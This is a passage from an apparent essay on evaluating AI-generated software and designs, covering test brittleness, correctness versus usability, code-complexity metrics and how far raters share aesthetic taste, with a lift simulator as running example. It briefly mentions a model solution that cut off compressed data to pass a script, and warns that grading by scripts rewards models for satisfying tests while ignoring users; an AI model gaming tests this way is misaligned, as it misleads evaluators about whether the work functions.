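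Reading the code therefore tends to let broken features pass, while operating the page tends to miss working ones. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran 502 small checks of web pages. GPT-4.1, reading the code, recognised 90.0% of the working features, but 27.9% of the features it passed did not work. An agent operating the pages recognised only 70.3% of the working features, and 17.6% of the features it passed did not work. It is sensible to combine the methods by reading the code for likely faults and then trying to trigger them on the page. People make fewer operating errors than agents, but they too can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences of calls.

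### Functional equivalence

Two builds are functionally equivalent with respect to a requirement if both satisfy it, even if they differ in other ways. For example, one lift simulator might have a numbered button for each floor, while another lets the user click on the floor itself, but both let the user call the lift. A script that looks for a button with the internal name "call-3" will fail the second simulator, and will also fail the first if the button has a different name.

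Fixed tests make this mistake because people usually write them with one particular solution in mind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task in which models had to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so valid solutions without a function of that name failed. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found that 35.5% of them had tests that enforced unstated details like this. It had picked tasks that its o3 model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

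Graphics raise the same problem. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), a system that generates coding tasks and tests, at first produced a test that required a badge image to match an example byte for byte, although the task did not specify the font size or padding.

Yao and colleagues describe a well-formed task with three nested sets:

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

Here B(T) is the behaviour the tests check, B(P) is what the prompt requires, and B(G) is what the reference solution does. If a requirement is in B(P) but outside B(T), a build can violate it and still pass. The prompt does not require behaviour that is in B(G) but outside B(P), so tests that check any of it will fail correct builds that behave differently.

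One set of tests can both accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) describes a function that must return a sorted version of a list without changing the original. If the tests check only the order of the result, they will pass a function that also changes the original list. They will also fail a correct function if they expect tied items in a particular order and it returns them in another. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found both kinds of fault in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

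Evaluators can make tests less brittle by writing them to refer to what the user sees. *RecreationWorld* (2026) has its tests look for "the link named Pricing" instead of a label in the code. Pages with different code can then pass, but different wording, such as a link named "Plans", would still fail.

*UserSWE* (2026) lets builders appeal when a test rejects an acceptable answer. In one task, the test called a battery-level function by the name used in the reference solution, but a model had written a function that gave the same results under another name. The appeal process rewrote the test to find the function by its form, kept every expected result, and confirmed that the new test still failed on the unfixed program. The benchmark granted 51.2% of appeals.

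*AppBench*, a 2025 Stanford course project by McLaughlin, Mo and colleagues, found that fixed tests for web apps were brittle, tests written afresh for each app varied too much, and an agent told simply to "evaluate" an app was inconsistent. The team settled on a script for each request that could use a browser agent wherever the page was ambiguous. A similar approach seems reasonable for the lift simulator. An agent would find out how to call the lift on each page, and a script would then make the same 20 calls on every page.

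### Visible state and good art

Whether a player can see the score is a matter of correctness as well as looks, because a game that hides the score leaves out information the player needs. *Game-Creation-Agents* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades functional visuals separately from art and presentation. The first grade covers whether the required game state, values and feedback are visible, and the second covers whether the game looks coherent, readable and finished. In a lift simulator, plain grey digits showing the current floor would do well on functional visuals and poorly on art and presentation.

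The Tencent team used these measures to compare its own game-building system, GCA, with OpenGame, an open-source system. Each system built one game for each of 20 prompts. Scripts tested the mechanics and content through real clicks and key presses, and GPT-5.6 graded both visual measures from screenshots and video frames. The team scored every game three times without rebuilding it. The table gives the means and standard deviations on a scale from 0 to 1.

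| Measure | GCA | OpenGame |
|---|---|---|
| Core mechanics | 0.852 ± 0.144 | 0.655 ± 0.267 |
| Content depth | 0.712 ± 0.286 | 0.651 ± 0.267 |
| Functional visuals | 0.711 ± 0.192 | 0.667 ± 0.248 |
| Requirement satisfaction (all items from the three measures above) | 0.786 ± 0.151 | 0.656 ± 0.247 |
| Art and presentation | 0.797 ± 0.099 | 0.827 ± 0.068 |

These standard deviations combine differences between games with differences between repeat scorings of the same game, so they don't measure how repeatable the scoring is. As a rough check, if we treat the 20 games per system as independent samples, the gap in core mechanics is about three standard errors and the gap in requirement satisfaction about two. The other three gaps are roughly one standard error or less, so the scores are good evidence that GCA's games work better but weak evidence about either visual measure.

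Ten people also rated all 20 pairs from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had made which game. On functional visuals, they rated the systems almost equally, with 3.33 for GCA and 3.29 for OpenGame. On art, they preferred GCA by 3.57 to 3.03, the reverse of the automated result. A single grade for "visuals" would have hidden that people and the judge model disagreed mostly about the art. The two measures still overlap, because readability counts towards art, so a game with an illegible score could lose marks on both.

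### Leaving looks out

AfterQuery's *App-Bench*, which the company describes on its own website, does not grade appearance. It has six prompts for web applications, such as a hospital dashboard and a financial one. Each prompt lists 20 to 40 requirements, each worth one point with no partial credit. Two experienced developers use the finished application and grade it independently, then re-examine any items they disagree on and agree on a grade. In December 2025, AfterQuery tested ten tools and counted the best of three attempts at each application. Orchids came first with 76.8%, ahead of Claude Code with 67.5%.

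AfterQuery calls this "a purely objective assessment", which is too strong. When the two developers regrade together, they catch slips, such as a feature that one of them overlooked, but the more confident developer can also prevail when they interpret an item differently. The company does not report how often the two disagreed before regrading, and that figure would have helped readers judge how objective the items were.

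The rubric also follows the prompt's list of requirements, so it omits implied ones. AfterQuery notes that almost none of the applications had a layout suited to phones and calls this "a common implicit expectation", but doesn't grade it. Appearance affects the score only when it stops a feature from working, as in one application where another element covered almost the whole interface.

### A page that nobody can operate

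Suppose a request asks for one page with four floors, a call button on each floor, and a lift that answers every call and keeps its doors closed while moving. A model builds all of this underneath an opaque welcome panel that the user cannot close. When a script triggers the buttons through the page's code, the lift answers every call, but no user can press a button.

One could reasonably call this page correct. The request didn't mention a welcome panel, and if raters can fail pages on unstated grounds, they can fail almost anything. The lift's logic, which was most of the work, is sound, and removing the panel might take one line of code. An evaluator who grades usability separately can give the page 5 for correctness and 1 for usability, which helps a developer locate the fault more precisely than two low grades would. Raters who say "nobody could operate it" sometimes just didn't find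 the right key.

On the other hand, people ask for a simulator in order to use it, so the request plainly implies that it must be usable. The page arguably fails an explicit requirement too, because the "call button" exists in the code but nobody can press it. Calling the page correct would also reward models for satisfying the script while ignoring the user, as the solution that cut the end off its compressed data did.

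The case against is stronger, and the definition of correctness supports it, since being operable is an implied requirement. The concern about unstated grounds is still a good reason to keep that requirement narrow. A page should fail on correctness only if its intended users, with ordinary equipment and reasonable effort, cannot do the main thing it is for. If they can do it but find it slow or confusing, the problem is usability. AfterQuery makes much the same distinction in its exception for looks that stop a feature from working.

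To apply this rule, a grader still has to decide who the intended users are. Most people at a desk can operate a lift simulator that responds only to a mouse, but someone who relies on a keyboard can't. The simulator is incorrect if the request came from a school that must serve every pupil, but the grader may not be able to tell from the prompt who it is for.

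## Implementation complexity as a merit and as a cost

People can reasonably disagree about whether a complex lift simulator is better than a simple one, though everyone agrees that a correct one is better than a faulty one. Raters use "complexity" in two senses. Some mean ambition, which is how much the artefact does and how many of its parts work together. Others mean burden, which is how hard the code is to read, change and trust. Ambition usually counts in an artefact's favour, while burden is a drawback for whoever has to maintain it.

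In the running example, a 5 for complexity meant the most elaborate build, so the grades measured ambition. Suppose one evaluator averages each model's three grades. A second evaluator regards complexity as a drawback and reverses that scale before averaging, by subtracting each complexity grade from 6.

| Model | Aesthetics | Correctness | Complexity | Average | Reversed complexity | New average |
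|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.0 | 1 | 2.67 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.33 | 4 | 4.0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | 3 | 3.67 |

Model A drops from first to last and model B rises from last to first, even though nobody has reviewed the pages again. Model C keeps the same average because its complexity grade of 3 is the middle of the scale. Without the complexity grade, A would average 3.5 and the other two would tie on 4.0, so A led only because its elaborate build earned a high complexity grade.

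Reversing the scale is also crude, because ambition and burden are not opposites. Model A might control all six cars with one short, clear routine, while model B's code for its single lift might be tangled. More features usually need more code, so evaluators should judge burden by whether the code is harder to work with than its features require. An evaluator who cares about both ambition and burden should grade them separately, but can leave burden out for a throwaway page that nobody will edit.

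### A scale for ambition

Xue, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CreBench*, grade ambition under the name "systemic complexity". Secondary-school students and AI systems drew solutions to practical problems, such as getting cargo across a river, and three experts graded the drawings on this and other criteria. In shortened form, the anchors are:

| Grade | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 | Interdependent parts, each with its own purpose, form a fully integrated system. |
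| 4 | Parts such as loaders, carriers and control units work together in a clear sequence. |
| 3 | Several parts have basic roles, and some of them depend on others. |
| 2 | There are two or more parts, but they work separately or have unclear roles. |
| 1 | There is one isolated part. |

Coordination between parts raises a grade on this scale more than the number of parts does. A chart of made-up waiting times would add little to a lift simulator's grade, because it wouldn't be connected to the cars. Model B's page arguably fits the anchor for a 4, since its buttons, car, doors and display work together in sequence. Model A's page might score no higher than a 4 as long as its cars don't respond to some calls, so a scale like this partly measures correctness too.

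It also penalises simple solutions. A plain raft may be the best way to cross the river, but it would get a 1 because it has only one part. Xue and colleagues grade effectiveness and ease of construction separately, so the raft could earn marks there, but a machine with pulleys that did equally well on those criteria would still score higher. After two training sessions, the experts' chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.71 across all twelve criteria, though agreement on complexity alone may have been higher or lower.

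### A score for burden

In *COMPASS*, Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues (2025) treat complexity as a fault. They had three models write 64 solutions to each of 50 programming contest problems. They tested whether the solutions were correct and ran fast enough, and measured quality with CodeScene, a program that analyses code without running it. CodeScene marks code down for heavy branching, nested conditions and overlong functions, among other things.

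Quality correlated weakly with correctness (0.089) and efficiency (0.022). Meaden and colleagues conclude that quality is a separate dimension of performance. This is plausible, but the quality scores varied little, which tends to lower a correlation. The three models averaged between 89.2 and 93.2 out of 100. The correlation between quality and correctness also differed by model, at 0.359 for Claude Opus 4 and −0.014 for o4-mini-high.

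The high scores are also hard to interpret. CodeScene flagged 65% to 74% of each model's solutions for containing a function with too many branches, yet the average score was around 90. A developer would learn more from the list of faults than from the score. Contest solutions are also short programs that nobody has to maintain, so their complexity matters less than it would in maintained software.

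### Measures taken from the code

Lines of code is the simplest measure of complexity, but a programmer can change it by reformatting the code, without making the program easier or harder to follow.

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent routes through a program. To calculate it, one draws the program as a graph in which each node is a step and each edge is a possible move from one step to the next. The formula is

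M = E − N + 2P

where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes, and P the number of connected components, meaning separate pieces of the graph. For a single function, P is 1. The function below counts how many people have called the lift from above its current floor.

```
def calls_above(calls, floor):
    count = 0
    for call in calls:
        if call > floor:
            count = count + 1
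    return count
```

This function has five nodes: set the count to zero, check whether any calls remain, compare a call with the current floor, add one, and return the count. Six edges join them. One leads from setting the count to the check. From the check, the program moves either to the comparison or to the return. From the comparison, it either adds one or goes back to the check. After adding one, it goes back to the check. The complexity is therefore 6 − 5 + 2 × 1 = 3. For a function like this, a shortcut is to count the decisions, here the loop and the condition, and add one.

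In 2017, the software company SonarSource introduced a newer measure, cognitive complexity, to reflect how hard code is to understand. It adds one point for each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, and an extra point for each level of nesting. In the example, the loop adds 1 and the condition inside it adds 2, for a total of 3.

The two measures agree on this function but can differ widely. Suppose another function looks up the names of 40 floors in a `switch` statement, which is a list of alternatives, with a default for any other floor. Its cyclomatic complexity is 41, but its cognitive complexity is 1. Most readers would find such a list tedious but not difficult, so cognitive complexity is the more sensible measure here.

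### How well the measures predict understanding

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, combined data from ten experiments in which people read 427 pieces of code. Cognitive complexity correlated at 0.54 with the time people took, −0.29 with their ratings of how easy the code was to understand, and −0.13 with the correctness of their answers about it. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people compensated for difficult code by spending longer on it. These correlations don't control for the length of the code, which may explain part of the link with time.

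Results for cyclomatic complexity are mixed. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023) found that cyclomatic and cognitive complexity both correlated moderately with how hard developers thought code was to understand. But *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) reports that Lavazza and colleagues' models, which predicted reading time from code metrics, were off by about 30% on average. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe an exam study in which cyclomatic complexity correlated with how well students worked out a program's output, but not with how well they explained what it did. The measure may reflect the effort of following each step better than the effort of understanding the program's purpose.

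Longer programs tend to have more branches, so cyclomatic complexity may be little more than an indirect measure of length. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 118 components of programs that use language models. It compared complexity measures with maintenance history rather than human ratings, counting repeated bug fixes, the months in which a component changed, and the people who changed it. Cyclomatic complexity had an average correlation of 0.39 with these three counts, but only 0.06 after controlling for lines of code.

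Of the 52 measures Xu and colleagues tried, only ten were still significantly associated with all three signs after the same adjustment. Most of the ten counted distinct things, such as the places where a program calls a language model or the stores of information a component manages. For a lift simulator, the number of separate variables that record a car's position might therefore be a better indicator of maintenance burden than the number of branches. Maintenance history is an imperfect measure of burden, though, because a popular component attracts changes and contributors even if its code is clear.

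Measures based only on the code also do not account for differences between readers. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) distinguishes understandability from complexity because how well a developer understands a program depends partly on what they already know. An engineer who has worked on lifts will probably follow model A's code faster than an equally good programmer who has not.

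### Tests and developers' preferences

Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, compared automated tests with developers' opinions of a whole project. They asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 to build a program that works out an evolutionary tree from the DNA of different species. Each model made three attempts, using the same 14 prompts. The researchers repaired minor errors that stopped programs from running, then ran seven tests on each attempt. SonarQube, a code checker, gave all nine programs an A for maintainability.

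Ten developers then reviewed one program from each model. They rated 14 statements about each program's structure, comments and ease of use, and chose the program they would prefer to work on. DeepSeek's program had passed five tests, the most of any attempt, but six developers chose Claude's and four chose DeepSeek's. The researchers had meant to select programs by test results, but according to the paper, the Claude program reviewed was its first attempt, which passed only two tests, rather than its third, which passed three.

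Developers may prefer readable code that works less well, perhaps because they expect to be able to fix it. However, ten people choosing between two programs at random would split six to four or more unevenly about three-quarters of the time. The result for GPT-4.1 is clearer. Its program passed four tests and SonarQube gave it an A for maintainability, but none of the developers chose it. Some complained about its chaotic structure and lack of documentation, which the grade did not reflect.

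### Measuring burden by changing the code

A more direct way to measure burden is to have someone change the code and see how often they succeed. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends similar evidence, such as how often changes cause failures and how long developers take to modify the code afterwards. Such studies are slow, and the review *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) found that researchers often relied on automated code analysis instead. Coding agents now make the direct test easier to run because they can make the changes.

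Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, took 1,377 tasks from benchmarks based on real software projects. For each task, they removed the contents of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the project's existing tests, so the agent's version and the human version both worked. The agent then attempted the same further change to each.

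In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents succeeded less often when they built on agent code than on human code. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, from 45.2% on human code to 32.0% on agent code. Measures such as cyclomatic complexity mostly failed to explain which changes went wrong. Small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors were better predictors. The gap may be partly due to training, since models may have already seen the human versions of public projects. The study also measures how hard the code was for agents to work with, and people may struggle with different things.

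A single change cannot show how burden builds up. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the requirements grow, across 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, an agent first builds a search tool for Python files and later has to add support for other programming languages. If the agent wrote the first version only for Python, it may have to rewrite much of it.

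Orlanski and colleagues measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity found in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. They weight each function by its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Suppose a lift simulator has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, for a weight of 20 × 10 = 200. It also has five functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, each with a weight of 4 × 5 = 20, for a total of 100. The erosion is 200 / 300, or 0.67. Splitting the large function into three could reduce this to zero, even if a reader then had to jump between the three to follow the code.

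Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-written Python projects. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the human projects. These figures are not directly comparable, because the agents were writing small programs from scratch, while the human projects ranged from hobby code to major frameworks.

When a prompt warned GPT-5.5 against verbose and over-engineered code, its code's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models that Orlanski and colleagues tried with such prompts, the code generally started cleaner but still got worse as the agents extended it.

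Newer models have reduced some kinds of burden more than others. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, which uses the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra at a very high effort setting has a verbosity (the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy) of 0.158, compared with 0.319 for GPT-5.5. But Astra's erosion is higher, at 0.559 compared with 0.494, and it rises to 0.701 at medium effort, so the burden depends on the settings as well as the model.

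Evaluators can also write tests for the structure of the code. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) does this for edits to existing programs, and found some edits that worked but failed the structural checks. AI coding tools passed 53.5% of the smallest cases but 20.6% of those with several steps. Such tests identify a particular fault, which a general complexity score does not, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as good structure.

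### Difficulty in diving

Competitive diving rewards difficulty with a multiplier. Judges score the execution of each dive from 0 to 10, and officials discard the highest and lowest scores, add up the rest and multiply the total by the dive's degree of difficulty. A dive of difficulty 3.0 with three remaining scores of 7 earns 21 × 3.0 = 63 points, while a dive of difficulty 2.0 with three 9s earns 27 × 2.0 = 54.

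If correctness counts as execution and the original complexity grade as difficulty, this rule gives the lift simulators scores of 2 × 5 = 10 for A, 5 × 2 = 10 for B and 4 × 3 = 12 for C. Model C wins, but only because the rule treats a 5 for complexity as five times as difficult as a 1. If the multiplier instead rose by 0.1 per complexity grade, from 1.0 to 1.4, the scores would be 2.8, 5.5 and 4.8, and model B would win. The grades give no basis for choosing between the two multipliers.

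A rater who judges difficulty from a finished web page may give model A credit for a tower that merely looks hard to build. Diving avoids this problem because divers must announce their dives in advance and each dive's difficulty comes from a published table. A diver therefore cannot earn a higher multiplier by making an easy dive look complicated.

An artefact's complexity is also a poor guide to how hard it was to make. Xu and colleagues separate the structure of an implementation from the difficulty of the problem it solves. A page with 40 separately coded floors is complex but easy to write, whereas a short routine that keeps lift waiting times low may be hard to get right. Task difficulty is the same for every model given the same prompt, so multiplying their scores by it cannot change their order on that prompt, though it gives harder prompts more weight in an average.

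A multiplier makes more sense when the prompt is meant to show what models can do. Evaluators could publish a list of features in advance, such as several cars that share calls, and set each feature's difficulty by how often models fail to build it. They would count a feature only if it worked, so model A would get no extra credit for its six cars until they answered every call. The case for a multiplier is weak for the original prompt, because someone who just wants a lift simulator gains nothing from a tower being hard to build.

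## Aesthetic judgement and the limits of shared taste

An aesthetic grade records how good an artefact looks, regardless of whether it works. In the running example, model A's glass tower got a 5 and model B's grey shaft a 3. A rater who likes plain pages might reverse those grades, and no test could prove them wrong. By contrast, anyone could disprove the claim that model A's cars answer every call by pressing a few buttons. Still, people don't treat all aesthetic opinions as equally good. Most designers would ask a rater who preferred a page of overlapping, illegible text to look again. Before using aesthetic grades to compare models, an evaluator needs to know how far other people would agree with them.

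### Hume and Kant on taste

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), a study of designers' preferences, opens with a quotation from David Hume that ends "each mind perceives a different beauty". The quotation comes from *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), where Hume goes on to qualify this view.

Hume accepts that beauty is a feeling in the observer, and that a feeling can't be false. But he points out that nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby alongside Milton. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, meaning people with good sense and fine perception who have practised, compared many works and put aside prejudice. To illustrate fine perception, he retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Bystanders laugh at both until someone empties the barrel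 and finds a key on a leather strap.

A designer who senses that a layout is slightly off can be proved right, like the wine tasters in Hume's story, if a ruler shows that one column is three pixels out of line. The story is less helpful when everyone sees the same features but weighs them differently, as when two designers agree that a page is dense but only one of them likes it that way. Hume allows for this, since he thinks good critics can differ because of temperament or the customs of their time and country, without either being at fault. If he is right, expert raters should agree more than they would by chance, but not completely.

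Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), asks why people argue about beauty. People who call a building beautiful expect others to agree, which they don't expect when they say they like a certain wine. Kant presents the difficulty as an antinomy, a pair of claims that both seem true but contradict each other. Judgements of taste can't rest on concepts, because then people could settle them by proof. But they must rest on concepts, because otherwise people would have no grounds to argue about them or expect agreement. Kant resolves this by proposing that they rest on a concept too indefinite to supply a rule. People can point things out to each other and hope to agree, but they can't deduce that something is beautiful from a list of its features.

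On this view, meeting a rubric item such as "uses no more than three colours" may be a useful sign that a page looks good, but it can't prove it. The wording of the question also matters, because asking raters "Is it good?" instead of "Do you like it?" invites them to set aside preferences they know to be personal.

### Shared taste, private taste and error

Researchers can measure how much people agree by having several raters grade the same artefacts and splitting the variation in the grades into shared taste, private taste and error. Shared taste is the variation that comes from raters preferring the same artefacts. Private taste comes from individual raters consistently liking particular artefacts more or less than the group does. Error is the variation between a rater's repeated grades of the same artefact. Raters also differ in severity, which researchers can treat as either a grading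 habit or part of taste.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, explain how the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp turned this into a "beholder index". Raters grade every item twice, and a statistical model estimates the variance V that each source contributes. The index is

b₁ = V(private) / (V(private) + V(shared))

It is 0 if taste is entirely shared and 1 if entirely private. A second version, b₂, counts the variance in severity as private taste, adding it to both the top and bottom of the fraction.

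Suppose Ana and Ben each grade the three lift simulators for aesthetics and give the same grades again a week later, so there is no error.

| Rater | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Each rater's grades have a variance of 1. Their covariance, which measures how far the two sets of grades rise and fall together, is 0.5, and this is the estimate of shared taste. The remaining 0.5 is private taste, so b₁ = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Ana and Ben agree that model B's page is the worst-looking but disagree about which of the others is best. If Ben gave every page one grade less, b₁ would still be 0.5. The estimated variance in severity would be 0.33, so b₂ would be (0.5 + 0.33) / (0.5 + 0.33 + 0.5), or about 0.63. (Real studies need far more raters and pages than this.)

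*Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of how far people agree about the effects of artworks, doesn't strongly favour either index. b₁ seems more suitable for comparing models, because a rater who is equally harsh on every page doesn't change the models' order.

Without Ben's repeat grading, nobody could tell whether he really prefers model C's page to model A's or would have ranked them the other way on another day.

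### How much taste people share

Leder and colleagues had 95 young women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, grade 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces from 1 to 7, twice, a week apart. Among those who graded by their own taste, the private variance for paintings was 1.342 and the shared variance 0.460, so b₁, the private share of the total of the two, was 0.74. For faces it was 0.36. The researchers told the other participants to grade by what people in general would like, but b₁ was still 0.68 for paintings and 0.27 for faces. People therefore have different tastes and also disagree about what other people like.

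These figures depend on the items as well as the raters. If all the paintings had been about equally good, the raters would have had little to agree on, and the index would have been higher. Leder and colleagues chose a varied set for this reason.

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found that people agreed much more about faces and natural landscapes than about artworks and the insides and outsides of buildings. Each participant's own ratings were about equally consistent for every kind of image, so the lower agreement about artworks and buildings was not just error. *Beautiful nature* (2018), a press summary from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, adds that the kinds of image had the same order of agreement when people had to press keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen, which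 measures how much they want to see it. The researchers suggest that faces and landscapes matter to everyone's daily decisions in similar ways, while buildings and paintings do not.

Web pages are human-made, so by this account people should share relatively little taste in them. But the division between natural and human-made things is probably too simple. A voice is at least partly natural, yet *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* concluded from recordings of 22 classical singers that people differ greatly in which voices they like.

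Agreement also depends on what people are asked to judge. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, participants rated the gender of unfamiliar faces twice. Each person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87, and different people's ratings correlated at 0.79. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Dividing the agreement between people by each person's consistency gives a rough estimate of how much of their consistent judgement is shared, which is about 91% for gender and 60% for dominance. A panel might likewise agree on whether a page's text is legible but disagree on whether its colours go together.

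### Taste in websites

In a 2004 study, Talia Lavie and Noam Tractinsky had people rate websites on many descriptions and looked for ratings that rose and fell together. The two groups they found were "classical" aesthetics (qualities such as clean, clear and symmetrical) and "expressive" aesthetics (qualities such as creative, original and fascinating). Model B's grey shaft might get 4 for classical aesthetics and 1 for expressive aesthetics, while model A's glass tower might get 3 and 5. A single grade for aesthetics hides this difference, and two raters can disagree about that grade simply because they weight the two qualities differently.

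Taste varies partly by population. Katharina Reinecke and Krzysztof Gajos, in *Quantifying Visual Preferences Around the World* (2014), collected 2.4 million ratings of websites from nearly 40,000 people. Preferred levels of colour and visual complexity varied with country, gender and education. Women liked colourful sites more than men did, and more educated people generally preferred less colour. A panel drawn from one population will mistake that population's preferences for universal taste, because no member disagrees with them.

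### Asking designers

In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) asked experts to compare pairs of AI-built websites and answer, "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" Jung and colleagues chose this question because they thought that asking which page people liked would reduce professional standards to personal taste. Ten AI tools each built a site for each of 30 prompts, and 194 people with professional experience of interfaces made 4,075 comparisons. These experts had to view both pages in full and did not know which tool had made which.

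The question is close to Kant's distinction between liking something and calling it good. But the participants in Vienna still disagreed a lot when told to set their own taste aside, so the wording probably doesn't remove the influence of personal taste. Designers who have worked for many clients may be better than students at judging what other people want.

The question also covers more than looks, since a designer would hesitate to deliver a beautiful site with a broken menu. The results are therefore safer to read as overall grades, although Jung and colleagues describe the benchmark as isolating visual craft. Orchids won most often, in 67.5% of its comparisons, and also came first in AfterQuery's later test of whether applications worked. The experts were mostly English-speaking professionals, and Jung and colleagues note that expert taste correlates only moderately with what ordinary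 users like.

Peng and colleagues had 20 designers judge the same 600 pairs of mobile screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, but was only 54% to 57% for login pages, camera screens, media players and pages of terms.

Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some liked dense screens with many options, and others liked calm ones with few. They also disagreed about dark and light themes, decorative photographs, and whether one large button should dominate the screen. They mostly noticed the same features but valued them differently, which is the kind of disagreement Hume thought blameless.

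Because the designers judged each pair only once, the 62.4% figure reflects both personal taste and error. Peng and colleagues found that a model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's other choices better than a model trained on everyone's, even though the pooled data were 20 times larger. Random errors would not help predict a designer's other choices, so at least some of the disagreement was lasting personal taste.

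### Convergence and divergence

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), from the freelance creative network Contra, is based on the idea that evaluators should keep disagreement about taste instead of averaging it away. It uses "convergence" for agreement on shared, checkable standards and "divergence" for cases where several judgements can be valid at once. In the study, 28 creatives judged adverts, brand images, videos, landing pages and desktop apps on prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal. One advert, made by the image model Flux 2 Pro, got grades from 1 to 4 for visual appeal. One reviewer called it "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

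Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement between designers at three stages of the work (first ideas, mockups and final refinements). They used Kendall's W, which is 0 when raters' rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. For adverts, W rose from 0.345 to 0.436 and then 0.549, as the designers' comments turned to checkable matters such as typography. For landing pages, it fell from 0.484 to 0.293, then rose only to 0.333. Hopkins and colleagues explain that by the last stage every model's landing page worked acceptably, so designers chose by personal preference.

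The designers may also have disagreed about the landing pages because the pages were so close in quality. By the last stage, all four models averaged between 3.9 and 4.4 on each of the three criteria. Even raters with identical tastes will often rank nearly equal pages differently, because small errors are enough to change the order. Hopkins and colleagues say that professional disagreement in creative work reflects taste and not measurement error, but each designer compared each pair only once, so the study can't separate the two.

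The distinction is still useful for deciding what to ask of a model. Hopkins and colleagues recommend that models be reliable where experts agree and steerable where experts disagree. For example, a lift simulator should always have a legible floor display, but the user should be able to ask for a dark or light theme.

### Agreement criterion by criterion

Hopkins and colleagues report that designers agreed more about prompt adherence than about visual appeal, but their table breaks down agreement coefficients by model and stage, not by criterion. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, give an agreement figure for each criterion. They recruited two panels of five professional designers through Contra to judge posters, flyers, logos and similar work by four image models. One panel judged how the designs looked, and the other how well they matched a literal description.

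For each prompt, a designer ranked the four designs by comparing all six possible pairs. Zhu and colleagues compared two designers' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by six. If two designers order five pairs the same way and one differently, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Random rankings have an average tau of 0. The last column below gives the share of pairs that two designers put in the same order, which is (1 + tau) / 2.

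| Criterion | Panel | Mean tau | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested text is correct | Description | 0.224 | 61% |
| Layout matches the description | Description | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference | Description | 0.163 | 58% |
| Overall preference | Looks | 0.159 | 58% |
| Mood and tone | Looks | 0.147 | 57% |
| Colours match the description | Description | 0.144 | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | Looks | 0.128 | 56% |
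| Typographic craft | Looks | 0.119 | 56% |
| Colour harmony | Looks | 0.103 | 55% |

The order roughly fits the idea of convergence. Designers agreed most about whether the requested text was there and correctly spelled, and least about whether the colours went together. But agreement varied by only six percentage points across the criteria. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts, and the panels had different members, so some of the variation may come from the prompts or the designers.

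The designers who judged aesthetics agreed more about overall preference than about any of the four specific qualities. Splitting aesthetics into smaller criteria therefore did not make them more objective, though it may have helped them explain their choices.

Graders can disagree on checkable criteria too. The designers also marked each image's departures from the prompt as "none", "minor" or "major". Chance-corrected agreement on these marks was only 0.14 in one panel and 0.17 in the other, slightly lower than for the rankings. Most of the disagreement was about whether a small departure counted at all. The designers split only between "none" and "minor" on more than half of the images, and only between "minor" and "major" on 5%.

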